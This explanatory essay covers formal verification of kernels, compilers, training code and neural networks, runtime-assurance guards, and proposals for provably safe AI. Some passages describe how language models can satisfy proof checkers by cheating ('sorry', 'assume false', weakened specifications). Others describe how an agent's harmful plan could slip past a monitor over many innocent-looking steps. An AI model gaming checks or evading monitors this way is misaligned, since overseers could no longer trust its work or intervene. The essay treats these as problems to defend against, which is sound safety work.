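In 2009, the trusted base included the compiler, the assembly code, the kernel's startup code, cache management, and the hardware. By 2014, the team had proved that the compiled program matches the C code, which removed the compiler from that list (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*). They had also proved that the kernel enforces limits on which programs can access which data, and had calculated its worst-case execution times. The proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000 lines. By 2022, the proofs alone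 had passed a million lines (Andronick, *The seL4 Verification Journey*).

These results don't cover every version. In 2024, the seL4 Foundation counted 18 of 32 configurations as verified. It has since announced a proof of confidentiality for 64-bit Arm processors, meaning that one program can't learn another's information through the kernel without permission. According to Trustworthy Systems' *The seL4 verification project*, the proof about compilation covers only ARMv7 and 64-bit RISC-V processors. On others, users have to trust a compiler with hundreds of thousands of lines of code. Heiser (2026) warns that such a compiler probably has bugs and may interpret ambiguous parts of C differently from the proof.

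According to the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs*, in more than 15 years of tests and use, nobody has found the verified code violating its specification, but people have found small defects in every kind of unverified code in the kernel. The foundation promotes seL4, so it isn't a neutral source, but it also publishes the kernel's failures. Its *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* disclosed a bug in cache maintenance that could crash the kernel on 32-bit Arm processors. The bug affected even verified versions, because the proof assumes that the cache operations are correct.

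### A compiler and a helicopter

A compiler can put a bug into a correct program, as Anthropic found when a compiler bug caused Claude to drop its most probable tokens. To prevent this kind of error, Xavier Leroy and colleagues in France built CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the original does. By 2009, it had taken about three person-years and 42,000 lines of code and proof.

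Researchers at the University of Utah independently tested how much this helped. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs, then compiled each program with several compilers and compared the results. By 2011, they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested, including CompCert, had at some point silently produced wrong code. CompCert's errors came from parts the proof did not cover. In two cases, the proof's model of the PowerPC processor had left out a size limit on a number inside an instruction, much as Bentley's proof left out the size limit on whole numbers. After CompCert's developers fixed the early problems and extended the proof, about six years of processor time spent on testing found no more wrong code. CompCert had no errors in the stages that optimise a program, while all the other compilers did.

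In 2012, DARPA, the research agency of the US military, began its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which tested verified software against attacks. Engineers rebuilt the software of Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly without a pilot, and put seL4 on one of its computers. Professional hackers then got six weeks to attack it, starting with full control of the part of the computer that ran the camera. They could crash the camera's software, but they couldn't break out of it or interfere with the flight.

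The camera ran on Linux, which nobody had proved correct. The engineers only needed the kernel to isolate it from everything else. AI developers could use the same arrangement to separate a trained network from the code that records its actions or shuts it down. The separation would cover only what passes through the kernel, so an agent with permission to send messages could still send harmful ones.

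Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined what goes wrong around verified code. They reviewed and tested three verified distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate to store data or process requests even if some of them fail. They found 16 bugs. None was in the verified protocols, the rules by which the computers coordinate, but some could crash a server, give users wrong results or make a proof worthless:

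- Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the operating system, the disk and the network.
- Three were in the specifications.
- Two were in the verification tools, one of which could report success after the program that checks the proof had crashed.

This is a good record, because coordinating computers that can fail at any moment is hard and programmers often get it wrong. It also helps testers decide where to look. Fonseca and colleagues built tests aimed at the boundary between verified and unverified code, and these could detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

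A system can also fail even if every component meets its specification. In the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026), speaker Anjana Rajan argues that each part may behave exactly as proven "while the system as a whole remains unpredictable". One example is the mismatch between generation and training in reinforcement learning.

### Proving that a training program is correct

Training a network depends on the gradient, a list of numbers showing how much the network's error would change if each weight changed slightly. A network may still learn from a wrong gradient, but less well, so developers tend to blame the data or the settings. In *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017) aimed to rule out wrong gradients by proof. They wrote a training system called Certigrad in Lean, a language for writing programs, theorems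 and proofs together.

They explain the method with the function log(1 + e<sup>*x*</sup>), which is common in neural networks. Suppose a programmer writes its gradient as 1/(1 + e<sup>*x*</sup>). When the programmer tries to prove this, Lean reduces the claim to

1/(1 + e<sup>*x*</sup>) = e<sup>*x*</sup>/(1 + e<sup>*x*</sup>).

This equation is false in general, so the proof can't be completed. The right-hand side is the formula the programmer should have written. A test at *x* = 0 would have missed the error, because both formulas give 0.5 there. At *x* = 3, they give 0.05 and 0.95.

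Certigrad trains models that make random choices, so each run gives only an estimate of the gradient. Its main theorem is that the estimates are right on average:

E[*b*(*g*, *θ*, *X*)] = ∇<sub>*θ*</sub> E[cost(*g*, *X*)].

Here *g* is the model's structure, *θ* is its weights, *X* is the set of values that come up in one run, and E is the average over the random choices. The left side is the average of what the program *b* calculates, and the right side is the true gradient of the average error. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the necessary gradients exist. Selsam and colleagues wrote a tool to check these assumptions automatically and used it on a network that learns to compress and recreate images.

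The proof of Certigrad's correctness exposed two mistakes in a short piece of code for reusing intermediate results. The proof didn't make the finished system much slower, because it only needs to be checked during development. Certigrad learned as well as Google's TensorFlow on images of handwritten digits and took 7% longer for each pass through the data.

Selsam and colleagues left three things unproved. The theorem is about exact numbers, whereas the program rounds. The program also leaves most of its arithmetic to Eigen, a library they didn't verify. Finally, they assumed many standard facts of mathematics without proving them, which is risky because one false assumption can make anything provable. For example, the rule *x*/*x* = 1 can be used to prove that 0 = 1 if it lacks the condition that *x* isn't 0. They deliberately left out some conditions like this in their first draft. Restoring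 them later added two conditions to the theorem and required no changes to the code.

They considered rounding a separate and well-understood kind of error. The omission looks more serious now that rounding differences have caused whole reinforcement learning runs to collapse. The theorem also covers only the gradient of the objective the developers supply, so in 2019 such a system would have correctly calculated the gradient of the reward that OpenAI's researchers had reversed.

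The most direct successor is TorchLean, which George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) built in a newer version of Lean. Developers define and train models in it much as they do in PyTorch. George and colleagues proved that its gradients are correct for any model made from supported operations, provided the rule for each operation is correct. This theorem is also about exact numbers, but TorchLean adds a precise model of 32-bit arithmetic, including how it rounds. The researchers proved that the basic operations in this model of arithmetic give the exact result, correctly rounded, as long as no number becomes too large to store.

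TorchLean also prevents programs from combining arrays of numbers whose dimensions don't match, a common mistake in machine learning. Each array's type includes its dimensions, so Lean rejects a program with this mistake before it runs.

Fast training needs graphics chips, and the proof doesn't cover their routines. TorchLean's users have to test or assume that each routine matches the corresponding mathematical operation under stated conditions, which include the order of addition. They can avoid this by running the model of 32-bit arithmetic itself, but in one test on a small network that controls a machine, a step that took 0.015 seconds in PyTorch took about 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times as long. Nobody could train a large language model this way, though engineers can compare fast routines with the slow version on small examples. Like Certigrad's, TorchLean's theorem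 about gradients doesn't establish whether the trained network will behave well, which requires separate proofs about its weights.

### Proofs written by language models

The proof of seL4 took about half a working day for each line of C, assuming 220 working days a year. Few companies would pay for that much work on ordinary software. Language models could reduce the cost because a proof checker can reject their mistakes, so nobody has to trust the models or even understand the proofs. If a model has a 20% chance of finding a valid proof on each independent attempt, it has a 67% chance of finding one in five attempts, and the failed attempts use only computing time.

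Cryptographers already use a similar division of labour without language models. A program called CryptOpt makes random changes to low-level encryption code and keeps the fastest version. A verified checker then confirms that this version still computes the right function, so the random search does no harm.

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, tested how well language models can write both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They call this "vericoding", in contrast to "vibe coding", in which a model writes code from an informal description without a proof. They collected 12,504 specifications from textbook-style exercises, programming puzzles and the documentation of mathematical software, but excluded some from the main tests because they failed quality checks. Each model received a specification with gaps for the code and proof. If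 the checker rejected its answer, the model received the error messages and tried again, usually up to a total of five attempts.

The tasks used three languages. In Dafny and in Verus, a tool for the programming language Rust, automatic solvers fill in many of the small logical steps. In Lean, the model has to guide the proof in more detail.

| Language | Best single model | Solved by at least one of nine models |
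|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) | 82.2% |
| Verus | 30.9% (GPT-5) | 44.3% |
| Lean | 17.9% (GPT-5) | 26.8% |

The last column fairly measures what the models could do together, because the checker identifies the correct answer whichever model wrote it, but it overstates what a user of one model would get. The midpoint bug helps explain the gap between Dafny and Verus. Dafny's ordinary integers have no maximum, so (*lo* + *hi*)/2 is correct there, whereas Verus programs use Rust's fixed-size numbers, so the model also has to prove that nothing overflows. Bursuc and colleagues also suggest that the models had seen less Verus code in training, and had seen Lean used mostly for pure mathematics.

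The success rates in the table probably understate what is possible now, because the results are already old and developers have released much stronger models since. On an earlier benchmark of 782 Dafny programs, where models only had to add the hints that let the checker finish a proof, the best score rose from 68% in June 2024 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.1 about a year later.

Program size remains a problem. Most of the tasks need fewer than 100 lines of code, and the models failed more often when their solutions were longer. On 62 tasks about arithmetic with very large numbers, which cryptography depends on, the nine models together solved 48% in Dafny, 13% in Lean and 5% in Verus, even with ten attempts each. In a real project, a proof also has to fit with thousands of lines of existing code and proofs. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*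 (2026) therefore adds Dalek Bench, which tests models on completing and repairing Lean proofs inside an existing repository. This is closer to the work the seL4 team spent a person-year on when they changed how the kernel replies to messages.

### Proofs of the wrong thing

A model can satisfy a proof checker without doing what the user wanted, for instance by cheating. Lean's "sorry" command accepts a statement without proof, and in Dafny, writing "assume false" makes anything provable. A model might also replace the condition it must prove with "true". Bursuc and colleagues blocked these tricks by searching the answers for forbidden commands and preventing models from changing the specification. They also anticipated that a model might open a comment in one gap and close it in another, making the checker ignore the specification in between, but no model did this.

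A weak specification is harder to deal with. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list satisfies this, and the proof is trivial. The specification must also require that the output contain the same entries as the input. A human programmer would probably sort the list even without that requirement, because people know what sorting is for. A model that generates programs until a checker accepts one is more likely to produce the program that returns an empty list, for the same reason that a search finds whatever option a bug has made look best.

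Bursuc and colleagues inspected five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. In about 9% of cases, the specification was too weak, and in another 15% it was a poor translation from another language. So in roughly a quarter of the successes they inspected, the model had proved something different from what the benchmark's designers intended. People had written some of the weak specifications. The researchers point out that these are still valid tasks. That is true for testing proving ability, but these proofs don't assure someone who plans to run the program that it will do what was intended.

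Independent tests can catch some of these cases. Some Lean tasks came with tests, which the researchers hid from the models so that users of the benchmark could run them on the finished programs. If a sorting program returns nothing, running it on the list 3, 1, 2 would show the fault. People can also prove simple facts about the specification, such as that it allows only one output for each input.

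### What cheaper proofs would change

The seL4 team's records suggest how much human work would remain if language models wrote all the proofs. The abstract specification took about four person-months, less than 2% of the time spent on the proof. The specification, design and C code together took about 2.5 person-years, so a verified kernel might then take little more human work than an unverified one.

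This is probably too optimistic. The team changed the abstract specification about 300 times while working on the proof, many of those times because they discovered that the design was wrong. When a proof fails, somebody has to decide whether the code, the specification or the original idea is at fault. A model can suggest an answer, but if it is free to change the specification until the proof succeeds, the result may be as useless as the sorting program that returns nothing. So people would have to review the specification and every change to it. The seL4 specification is 4,900 lines of formal logic, which is shorter than the C code, but most programmers couldn't read it.

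Reducing the labor that proofs require could help most with code that changes often. Anthropic's engineers now merge code much faster than they did in 2024, and a company working at that pace can't spend a person-year repairing proofs after each important change. If models could repair the proofs overnight, developers could keep updating a verified component instead of freezing it or abandoning the proof.

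Specialists don't yet treat formal verification as the most urgent work. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of making AI more secure. Formal verification of security properties came ninth by importance, behind better permissions for AI agents in third place and research on getting AI to write more secure code in fifth. The paper discloses that one of its authors co-founded a company that sells tools for overseeing agents. The ranking is reasonable for companies that haven't yet taken cheaper precautions, but these priorities overlap. A system of permissions can fail if the software that enforces it has a bug. That software can be short, with exact rules about which agent may do what, so it is one of the parts of an AI core where a proof would be both affordable and worth having.

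## Proving properties of trained networks, and guarding what cannot be proved

A training program can have a complete proof of correctness and still produce a network that gives wrong answers. Suppose developers want a network that takes two numbers between 0 and 1 and outputs the square of their difference. They train it on four examples, (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1), for which the right answers are 0, 1, 1 and 0. Training might produce the network

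*f*(*x*<sub>1</sub>, *x*<sub>2</sub>) = ReLU(*x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>) + ReLU(*x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>),

where ReLU, a common building block of networks, replaces negative numbers by zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. This network gets all four examples right. Its error on them is zero, so the gradient is zero too, and a flawless training program would leave the weights as they are. But for the inputs 0.5 and 0, the network outputs 0.5 when the right answer is 0.25.

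Engineers who want assurance about a trained network have to prove something about the network itself. Such a proof usually shows that for every input in one range, the output stays within another. For a network that controls a car's brakes, it might show that at every speed up to 200 km/h, the network applies a pressure that the brakes can withstand.

### Three ways to bound a small network

Suppose the developers want to prove that *f* never exceeds 1 when both inputs are between 0 and 1. A test at (1, 0) gives an output of 1, so the maximum is at least 1, but no number of tests can show that it isn't higher elsewhere.

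The cheapest method of proof, interval bounds, works out the range of each quantity in turn:

1. *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub> is between −1 and 1, and so is *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>.
2. After ReLU, each of them is between 0 and 1.
3. Their sum is between 0 and 2.

This is correct, but the upper limit is twice the true maximum. The first term can reach 1 only at (1, 0), where the second term is 0. Interval bounds miss this connection because they treat the two terms as independent.

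Splitting the problem into cases restores it. If *x*<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as *x*<sub>2</sub>, the second term is zero and the output is *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is at most 1 − 0 = 1. If *x*<sub>2</sub> is larger, the first term is zero and the output is *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, which is also at most 1. Every input belongs to one of the two cases, so the maximum is exactly 1.

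A third method gets the same answer without splitting. Let *d* = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, which is between −1 and 1. Over that range, ReLU(*d*) never rises above the straight line (*d* + 1)/2, which touches it at both ends. Similarly, ReLU(−*d*) never rises above (1 − *d*)/2. Adding the two lines gives

(*d* + 1)/2 + (1 − *d*)/2 = 1.

*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) describes a method of this kind called CROWN, which expresses each limit as a formula in the original inputs, so terms that depend on the same input can cancel. The lines are still too high in the middle. They add up to 1 at *d* = 0, where the network's output is 0. These gaps accumulate in a network with many layers, and a tool that can't prove the property with straight lines alone has to start splitting.

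### Why the number of cases explodes

Each ReLU either passes its input on or outputs zero, so a network with *n* of them has up to 2<sup>*n*</sup> cases. Twenty ReLUs give about a million cases, and 300 give about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>.

Tools rarely need to check every combination. Some combinations are impossible, just as the two terms of *f* can't both be positive. Tools also don't need to split a ReLU whose input stays positive, or stays negative, throughout the range. The narrower the range of inputs, the more ReLUs behave this way, so it is much easier to prove something about small changes to one photograph than about all photographs.

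Nobody knows a method that avoids exponential growth for every network, and there is good reason to doubt that one exists. A network can encode a logic puzzle, with each input standing for a statement that is true or false, so that its output reaches a certain value only if the puzzle has a solution. A tool that could quickly verify any network could then quickly solve any such puzzle, which nobody has managed in decades of trying. Vorobyov and Ilyushin credit the 2017 paper that introduced a tool called Reluplex with the proof of this result, that verifying ReLU networks is "NP-complete". The result covers the worst case, so the networks that engineers care about may be easier to verify.

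### From Reluplex to the 2026 competition

Before Reluplex, researchers used general-purpose solvers, programs that determine whether a set of mathematical conditions can all hold at once. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) explains that such solvers handle a network's weighted sums easily, but that every ReLU adds an either/or choice, which multiplies the number of combinations to consider. According to *DeepSafe* (2017), Reluplex solves the conditions from the weighted sums first and deals with the ReLUs only when its solution violates them, so it can often ignore many of them. *Reluplex* (2017) reports that this worked on networks ten times as large as those earlier methods could analyse.

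Its test case was a prototype of ACAS Xu, a system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. The prototype has 45 networks, each with 300 ReLUs. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions and movements of two aircraft and scores five pieces of advice, such as turning left. The system follows the advice with the lowest score. An engineer might want to prove that when another aircraft is close and straight ahead, the advice to carry on never gets the lowest score. The original checks took between seconds and days, and some never finished.

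The ACAS Xu networks are now an easy test for verification tools. In July 2026, organisers of an annual competition ran thirteen tools on the same problems, using rented computers of equal cost. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools answered all 186 questions about ACAS Xu, with a limit of 116 seconds per question. The property held in 139 cases. In the other 47, the tools found a counterexample, an input for which the property fails. Engineers can confirm the failure by running the network on that input.

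The main part of the competition had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines the straight-line method with splitting and uses graphics chips to work on thousands of cases at once. It answered 94% of the questions. Its results varied a great deal from one kind of network to another:

| Network | Weights | What the tool had to prove | Proved | Counter-example | Unsolved |
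|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | The advice obeys a rule throughout a range of situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Wear of aircraft parts | 60,000–262,000 | The predicted lifetime stays within limits or changes in the right direction | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Sentence classifier | 4,000 | The class stays the same for similar sentences | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | The label survives slight changes to an image | 123 | 0 | 77 |
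| Medium-sized image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | The same | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | The same | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16, an image classifier | 138 million | The same | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The number of weights in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. VGG16 is by far the largest network in the table, and the winner settled every question about it, though some of those questions allowed only one pixel to change. The vision transformers are less than a thousandth of its size, yet more than a third of the questions about them remained open. No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks.

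Developers can make proofs easier by training a network with verification in mind, though this makes it somewhat less accurate. One set of networks in the competition, trained by a leading method of this kind, classifies small photographs into ten categories. One network, trained to withstand changes to each pixel of up to 2/255 of its range, classified 83.5% of the test images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was both right and stable under such changes for 66.0% of the test images. For a similar network trained to withstand changes of 8/255, the figures were 57.2% and 35.5%, and a self-driving car that misread signs that often would be of little use even if many of its correct readings were proved.

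Memory also limits what can be verified. In Vorobyov and Ilyushin's main test, verifying a network with one very wide layer took 27 gigabytes on one graphics chip. Dividing the calculation between two chips halved this, but for deeper networks their program had to use interval bounds for some of the layers, and the slack multiplied from layer to layer. With six layers, the bounds on the output were off by about 750. If each layer needlessly doubled the range, as in the example of *f*, ten layers would make it 1,024 times too wide. A second way of dividing the work left the bounds identical to the last digit but reduced peak memory by only 34–39%.

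### Mistakes by the verifiers

Trusting a proof means trusting the verification tool that produced it, and these tools have bugs too. The bugs can cause false alarms, which waste engineers' time, or, more seriously, false proofs, which could put a dangerous network into service. The competition deducts 150 points for a wrong answer and awards only 10 for a right one, yet eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. The winner gave one, and the fourth-placed tool, NeuralSAT, gave 94. Some of these were false alarms. The last-placed tool gave 955 incorrect answers, most of which seem to come from a late bug that spoiled its counterexamples.

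False proofs are hard to detect because usually nobody knows the right answer. The organisers therefore include networks built around logic puzzles whose solutions they know, and others with counterexamples hidden where ordinary searches are unlikely to find them. The questions about vision transformers lack these checks, since their designers removed nearly every image for which they could find a counterexample. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of these questions, far more than any other tool. It also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere, so its perfect score is only weak evidence that those proofs are correct.

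Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code. It had no incorrect answers, which means only that no other tool and no known solution contradicted it. Ladner and colleagues hope that the competition will eventually require tools to output a proof that a separate program can check, so that nobody has to trust the verifier.

Rounding causes a subtler problem. Many tools' proofs assume exact arithmetic, but real networks round their sums, so an output proved to be at most 1 might come out as 1.00001 on a real chip. The organisers test each counterexample on one fixed version of the software. If the output comes within 0.0001 of breaking the rule without breaking it, the tool that found the counterexample still gets full points, but the organisers don't count the counterexample against tools that claimed a proof. An engineer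 can allow for rounding by proving a slightly stricter limit than the one required, such as 0.999 instead of 1.

### The distance from language models

Qwen3-235B, the open model that gave 80 different answers about Richard Feynman, has about 1,700 times as many weights as VGG16 and three million times as many as the vision transformers. The vision transformers are the better comparison because language models share their basic design.

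Much of the difficulty with transformers comes from attention, which combines information from different parts of the input in a weighted average. The weights have to add up to 1, so changing the score of one part changes the weight of every other. *Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) presents a faster way to bound the average. Suppose an image has 49 parts, and the score of each can be anywhere in a known range. The average is lowest when every score is at the top or bottom of its range, which leaves 2<sup>49</sup>, or about 560 trillion, combinations. The lowest average always comes from giving top scores to the parts with the lowest values and bottom scores to the rest. Once a program has sorted the parts by value, it only has to choose how many get top scores, which leaves 50 options to try.

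This method raised the share of correctly classified images whose labels were proved stable from 46.5% to 92.5% for a network that only had to tell a handwritten 0 from a handwritten 1. For a network that recognised all ten digits, the share rose from 3.3% to 12.9%, even though the proofs covered smaller changes to the image.

Text also lacks the convenient ranges that images have. An engineer can let every pixel become slightly darker or lighter, but can't vary a word by a small amount. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that verification becomes infeasible when the inputs are all texts up to a certain length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of ten tokens, and a verifier that can only query the model might have to try them all. This argument doesn't apply to a verifier that uses the model's weights. Such tools can prove properties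 of all the variants of an image with 150,000 pixel values at once, even though there are more of these than there are ten-token texts. But they need a compact description of the inputs, and nobody has a good one for everything people might type.

The sentence classifier in the table shows one way round this. A large language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which a tiny second network then classifies. The designers took sentences such as questions about whether the user is talking to a robot, generated misspelt and reworded versions, and found the smallest 30-dimensional box containing the resulting numbers. The tools then had to prove that the second network gives the right class to every point in the box. They found counterexamples for 662 of the 1,080 boxes, though some of those points may not correspond to any real sentence. Even a successful proof doesn't cover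 the large model, and a new wording may fall outside the box.

No tool in the competition came close to proving a property like "this model will never help anyone break into a computer". Nobody has stated that rule precisely enough to check, so a more powerful graphics chip alone would not be enough.

### A simple guard for a complicated controller

The problem of stating the rule also arises with much simpler networks. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2017), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, ask how to specify the part of a self-driving car that distinguishes people from other objects. They suggest that engineers may not need to, because they can specify the behaviour of the whole car instead. For example, "Keep a minimum distance from every object while moving" is an exact requirement that doesn't mention the network.

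Runtime assurance enforces a rule like this without any proof about the network. In its classic form, the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, it has four parts:

- **An unproved controller**, which can be a trained network, does the work.
- **A monitor** watches for approaching danger.
- **A backup controller**, simple enough for engineers to prove correct, keeps the system safe.
- **A switch** decides which controller's command takes effect.

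*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (2022) writes the switching rule as

*u*<sub>act</sub> = *u*<sub>des</sub> if the predicted next state is in *C*, and *u*<sub>b</sub> otherwise.

Here *u*<sub>des</sub> is the command that the unproved controller requests, *u*<sub>b</sub> is the backup's command, *u*<sub>act</sub> is the command that takes effect, and *C* is the set of safe states. *C* must contain only states from which the backup can still keep the system safe, so a state doesn't belong in *C* merely because nothing bad has happened yet.

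Auto GCAS, which stops military aircraft from flying into the ground, is one example. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes its backup as a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and then pulls up. Suppose an aircraft is descending at 100 metres per second. If levelling the wings takes one second, it loses 100 metres of height. If it then pulls up with an upward acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, it loses another 100²/(2 × 40) = 125 metres before it stops descending. The manoeuvre needs 225 metres, or 275 with a margin of 50.

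If the monitor checks ten times a second, the aircraft falls 10 metres between checks. At 290 metres above the ground, the predicted height at the next check is 280 metres, so the pilot or autopilot keeps control. At 280 metres, the predicted height is 270, which is too low, so the switch transfers control to the backup at once. The aircraft levels out 55 metres above the ground. An aircraft in the same dive at 150 metres hasn't crashed yet, but the backup could no longer prevent a crash.

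A fixed minimum height would be a poor substitute for this calculation. At 200 metres per second, the aircraft would need 750 metres, including the margin, but applying that limit to everyone would constantly interrupt pilots who were flying low on purpose.

The guarantee holds however unpredictable the unproved controller is. If the aircraft starts in *C*, each command either keeps it in *C* or is replaced by a manoeuvre that works from where the aircraft is now. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) therefore predicts that runtime assurance will become more important as controllers come to rely on machine learning. The guarantee is strong evidence against the view that every decision mechanism has to be predictable, because in this arrangement only the guard has to be.

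Engineers don't always have to prove the backup correct in advance, either. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* describes a method in which the computer keeps simulating what the backup would do next. As long as the simulated path is safe, the computer stores it and lets the main controller continue. When the computer can no longer find a new safe path, the aircraft follows the last one stored. With this method, engineers have to trust the simulation instead of a proof about the backup.

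### When a guard can't give a guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the monitor can recognise the danger, the switch happens early enough, and the backup leads somewhere safe. For Auto GCAS, the first condition requires accurate readings and an accurate map. If the map shows a hill 100 metres lower than it is, the aircraft that was going to level out 55 metres above the ground will hit the hill. The second depends on how fast the system reacts, since the diving aircraft would descend another 200 metres during an extra two seconds of delay. The third would fail if the aircraft were heading towards a cliff too steep to climb over.

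Seshia and colleagues want designers to write down every assumption about the surroundings that the safety argument depends on, and to choose assumptions the system can check while running. A car can check that its sensors are working much more easily than it can check that the driver in the next lane is behaving as the designers' model of human drivers predicts.

Most existing work on self-driving cars uses runtime assurance for immediate dangers, such as collisions and leaving the road. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) extends it to whole journeys by checking whether a command would still let the car reach its checkpoints, avoid forbidden areas and stay within its remaining budget. These longer-term dangers are still easy to define.

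Some tasks for language models also meet the conditions. Suppose an AI agent buys office supplies with a budget of $500 and has spent $450. When it tries to buy a $60 lamp, a few lines of code can add the price to the amount already spent, block the purchase and refer it to a person. Engineers could prove those lines correct, and the agent would never overspend, however strangely it behaved. But the code checks only the total, so it would still let the agent spend $40 on something dangerous.

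Open-ended tasks usually fail the first condition. Whether medical advice is dangerous depends on the patient, and whether a program is malicious may depend on where somebody runs it. Developers can use a second language model as the monitor, but that monitor is also an unproved network. It may catch most harmful answers, which is useful, but there is no guarantee that it will catch them all. The two models may also make the same mistakes.

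A monitor has more time to check a chatbot than an aircraft, because the software can hold back an answer until the check is finished. Timing is more of a problem with an agent whose actions take effect slowly. If an agent writes a program that deletes files next month, or spreads a harmful plan over 50 steps that each look innocent, the monitor may not detect anything wrong until it is too late to intervene.

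The usual fallback for a language model is to refuse or to stop. That is safe when someone asks for a poem, but less safe when someone describes the symptoms of a heart attack. An agent may have no safe place to stop mid-task. If it is moving a hospital's records to a new system, and has deleted the old copy but not finished writing the new one, both stopping and carrying on could lose patients' data.

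## What a proof of correctness leaves open

Beyond proving a kernel or a guard correct, some researchers want a mathematical guarantee that a whole AI system, even one more intelligent than people, will do no serious harm. Such a proof needs an exact definition of harm, an accurate model of the world and hardware that works as described. Critics doubt that anyone can supply all of these, and some cite a theorem that seems to rule out checking programs at all.

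### Proposals for proving a whole system safe

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful computers should run only proof-carrying code, software that comes with a machine-checkable proof that it obeys stated rules. Secure hardware would check the proof before running the code. Their example is a terrorist group that wants to use AI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. Without safety proofs, the design program wouldn't run, the laboratory's DNA synthesiser wouldn't operate and the drones wouldn't take off.

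The AI could write both the code and the proof, while people kept control of the rules and the proof checker, which can be as short as 300 lines of code. Tegmark and Omohundro don't expect the finished systems to be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover how to solve a problem, and other AI tools would translate the solution into ordinary code. That is far off for large language models, because researchers often can't say what the signals inside even a mid-sized model consist of.

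Tegmark and Omohundro call provable safety the only path to controllable AI. Their argument relies on Gödel's completeness theorem, according to which a statement can be proved from a set of axioms if it is true in every situation the axioms allow. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof exists that it is safe, there must be some way to make it unsafe, which a powerful AI might find.

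The theorem holds for an exact rule about an exactly described machine, because someone could in principle list every state and check it. But a computer with one kilobyte of memory has 2<sup>8192</sup> states, a number with 2,467 digits. A proof may be too long for anyone to find, and attackers may never find a flaw that exists. The theorem therefore doesn't show that proof is the only path to safety, though it explains why a missing proof should worry people who face a very capable attacker.

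*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) gives a more general framework, in which a guaranteed safe system has three components. The world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings. The safety specification states which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification, provided the world model is right. This evidence can be a proof that a forbidden event never happens or a reliable upper limit on its probability.

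One of their examples is an AI that screens requests for synthetic DNA. Suppose a university orders a sequence, and the specification requires the probability of the product causing serious illness to be below one in a million. The world model relates molecular structures to disease and includes its own uncertainty, so it might give a range for this sequence, from one in 100 million to one in 5 million. The verifier confirms that the whole range is below the limit and issues a certificate, and the machine makes the DNA. If the range had extended to one in 100,000, the machine would have rejected the order, even though the sequence might have been harmless. The AI that designed the sequence can remain a black box, because the verifier checks only its output.

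### Stating what counts as harm

The screening example avoids the hardest part of the specification by counting only serious illness. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Because harm depends on who receives the advice, the specification would need a very detailed world model. Developers could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes is harmful, but then they would need a reliable way to extract its beliefs. "Harm" is also vague, and people disagree about borderline cases however much they know.

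Developers could use something they can measure as a stand-in for harm, such as the number of users who go to hospital within a month of asking for advice. But a system that searches hard for ways to keep that number low might persuade sick people to stay home. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore warn that a specification may have to be very accurate if the AI is good at planning. Learning the specification from people's choices doesn't solve the problem either, because many sets of preferences can explain the same choices, even with unlimited data.

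They reply that most approaches to AI safety need some formal statement of what the AI should do, so the difficulty isn't special to theirs. They add that AI could help by suggesting specifications and finding cases in which two candidates disagree. This second point is promising, because people often discover what they meant by looking at such cases. The first is less convincing. A panel of people can judge a chatbot's answers without agreeing on a definition of harm, whereas a proof needs a written definition first. The panel's judgements would be weaker evidence than a proof, but they would be about harm itself rather than a definition that might not capture it.

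### Modelling the world

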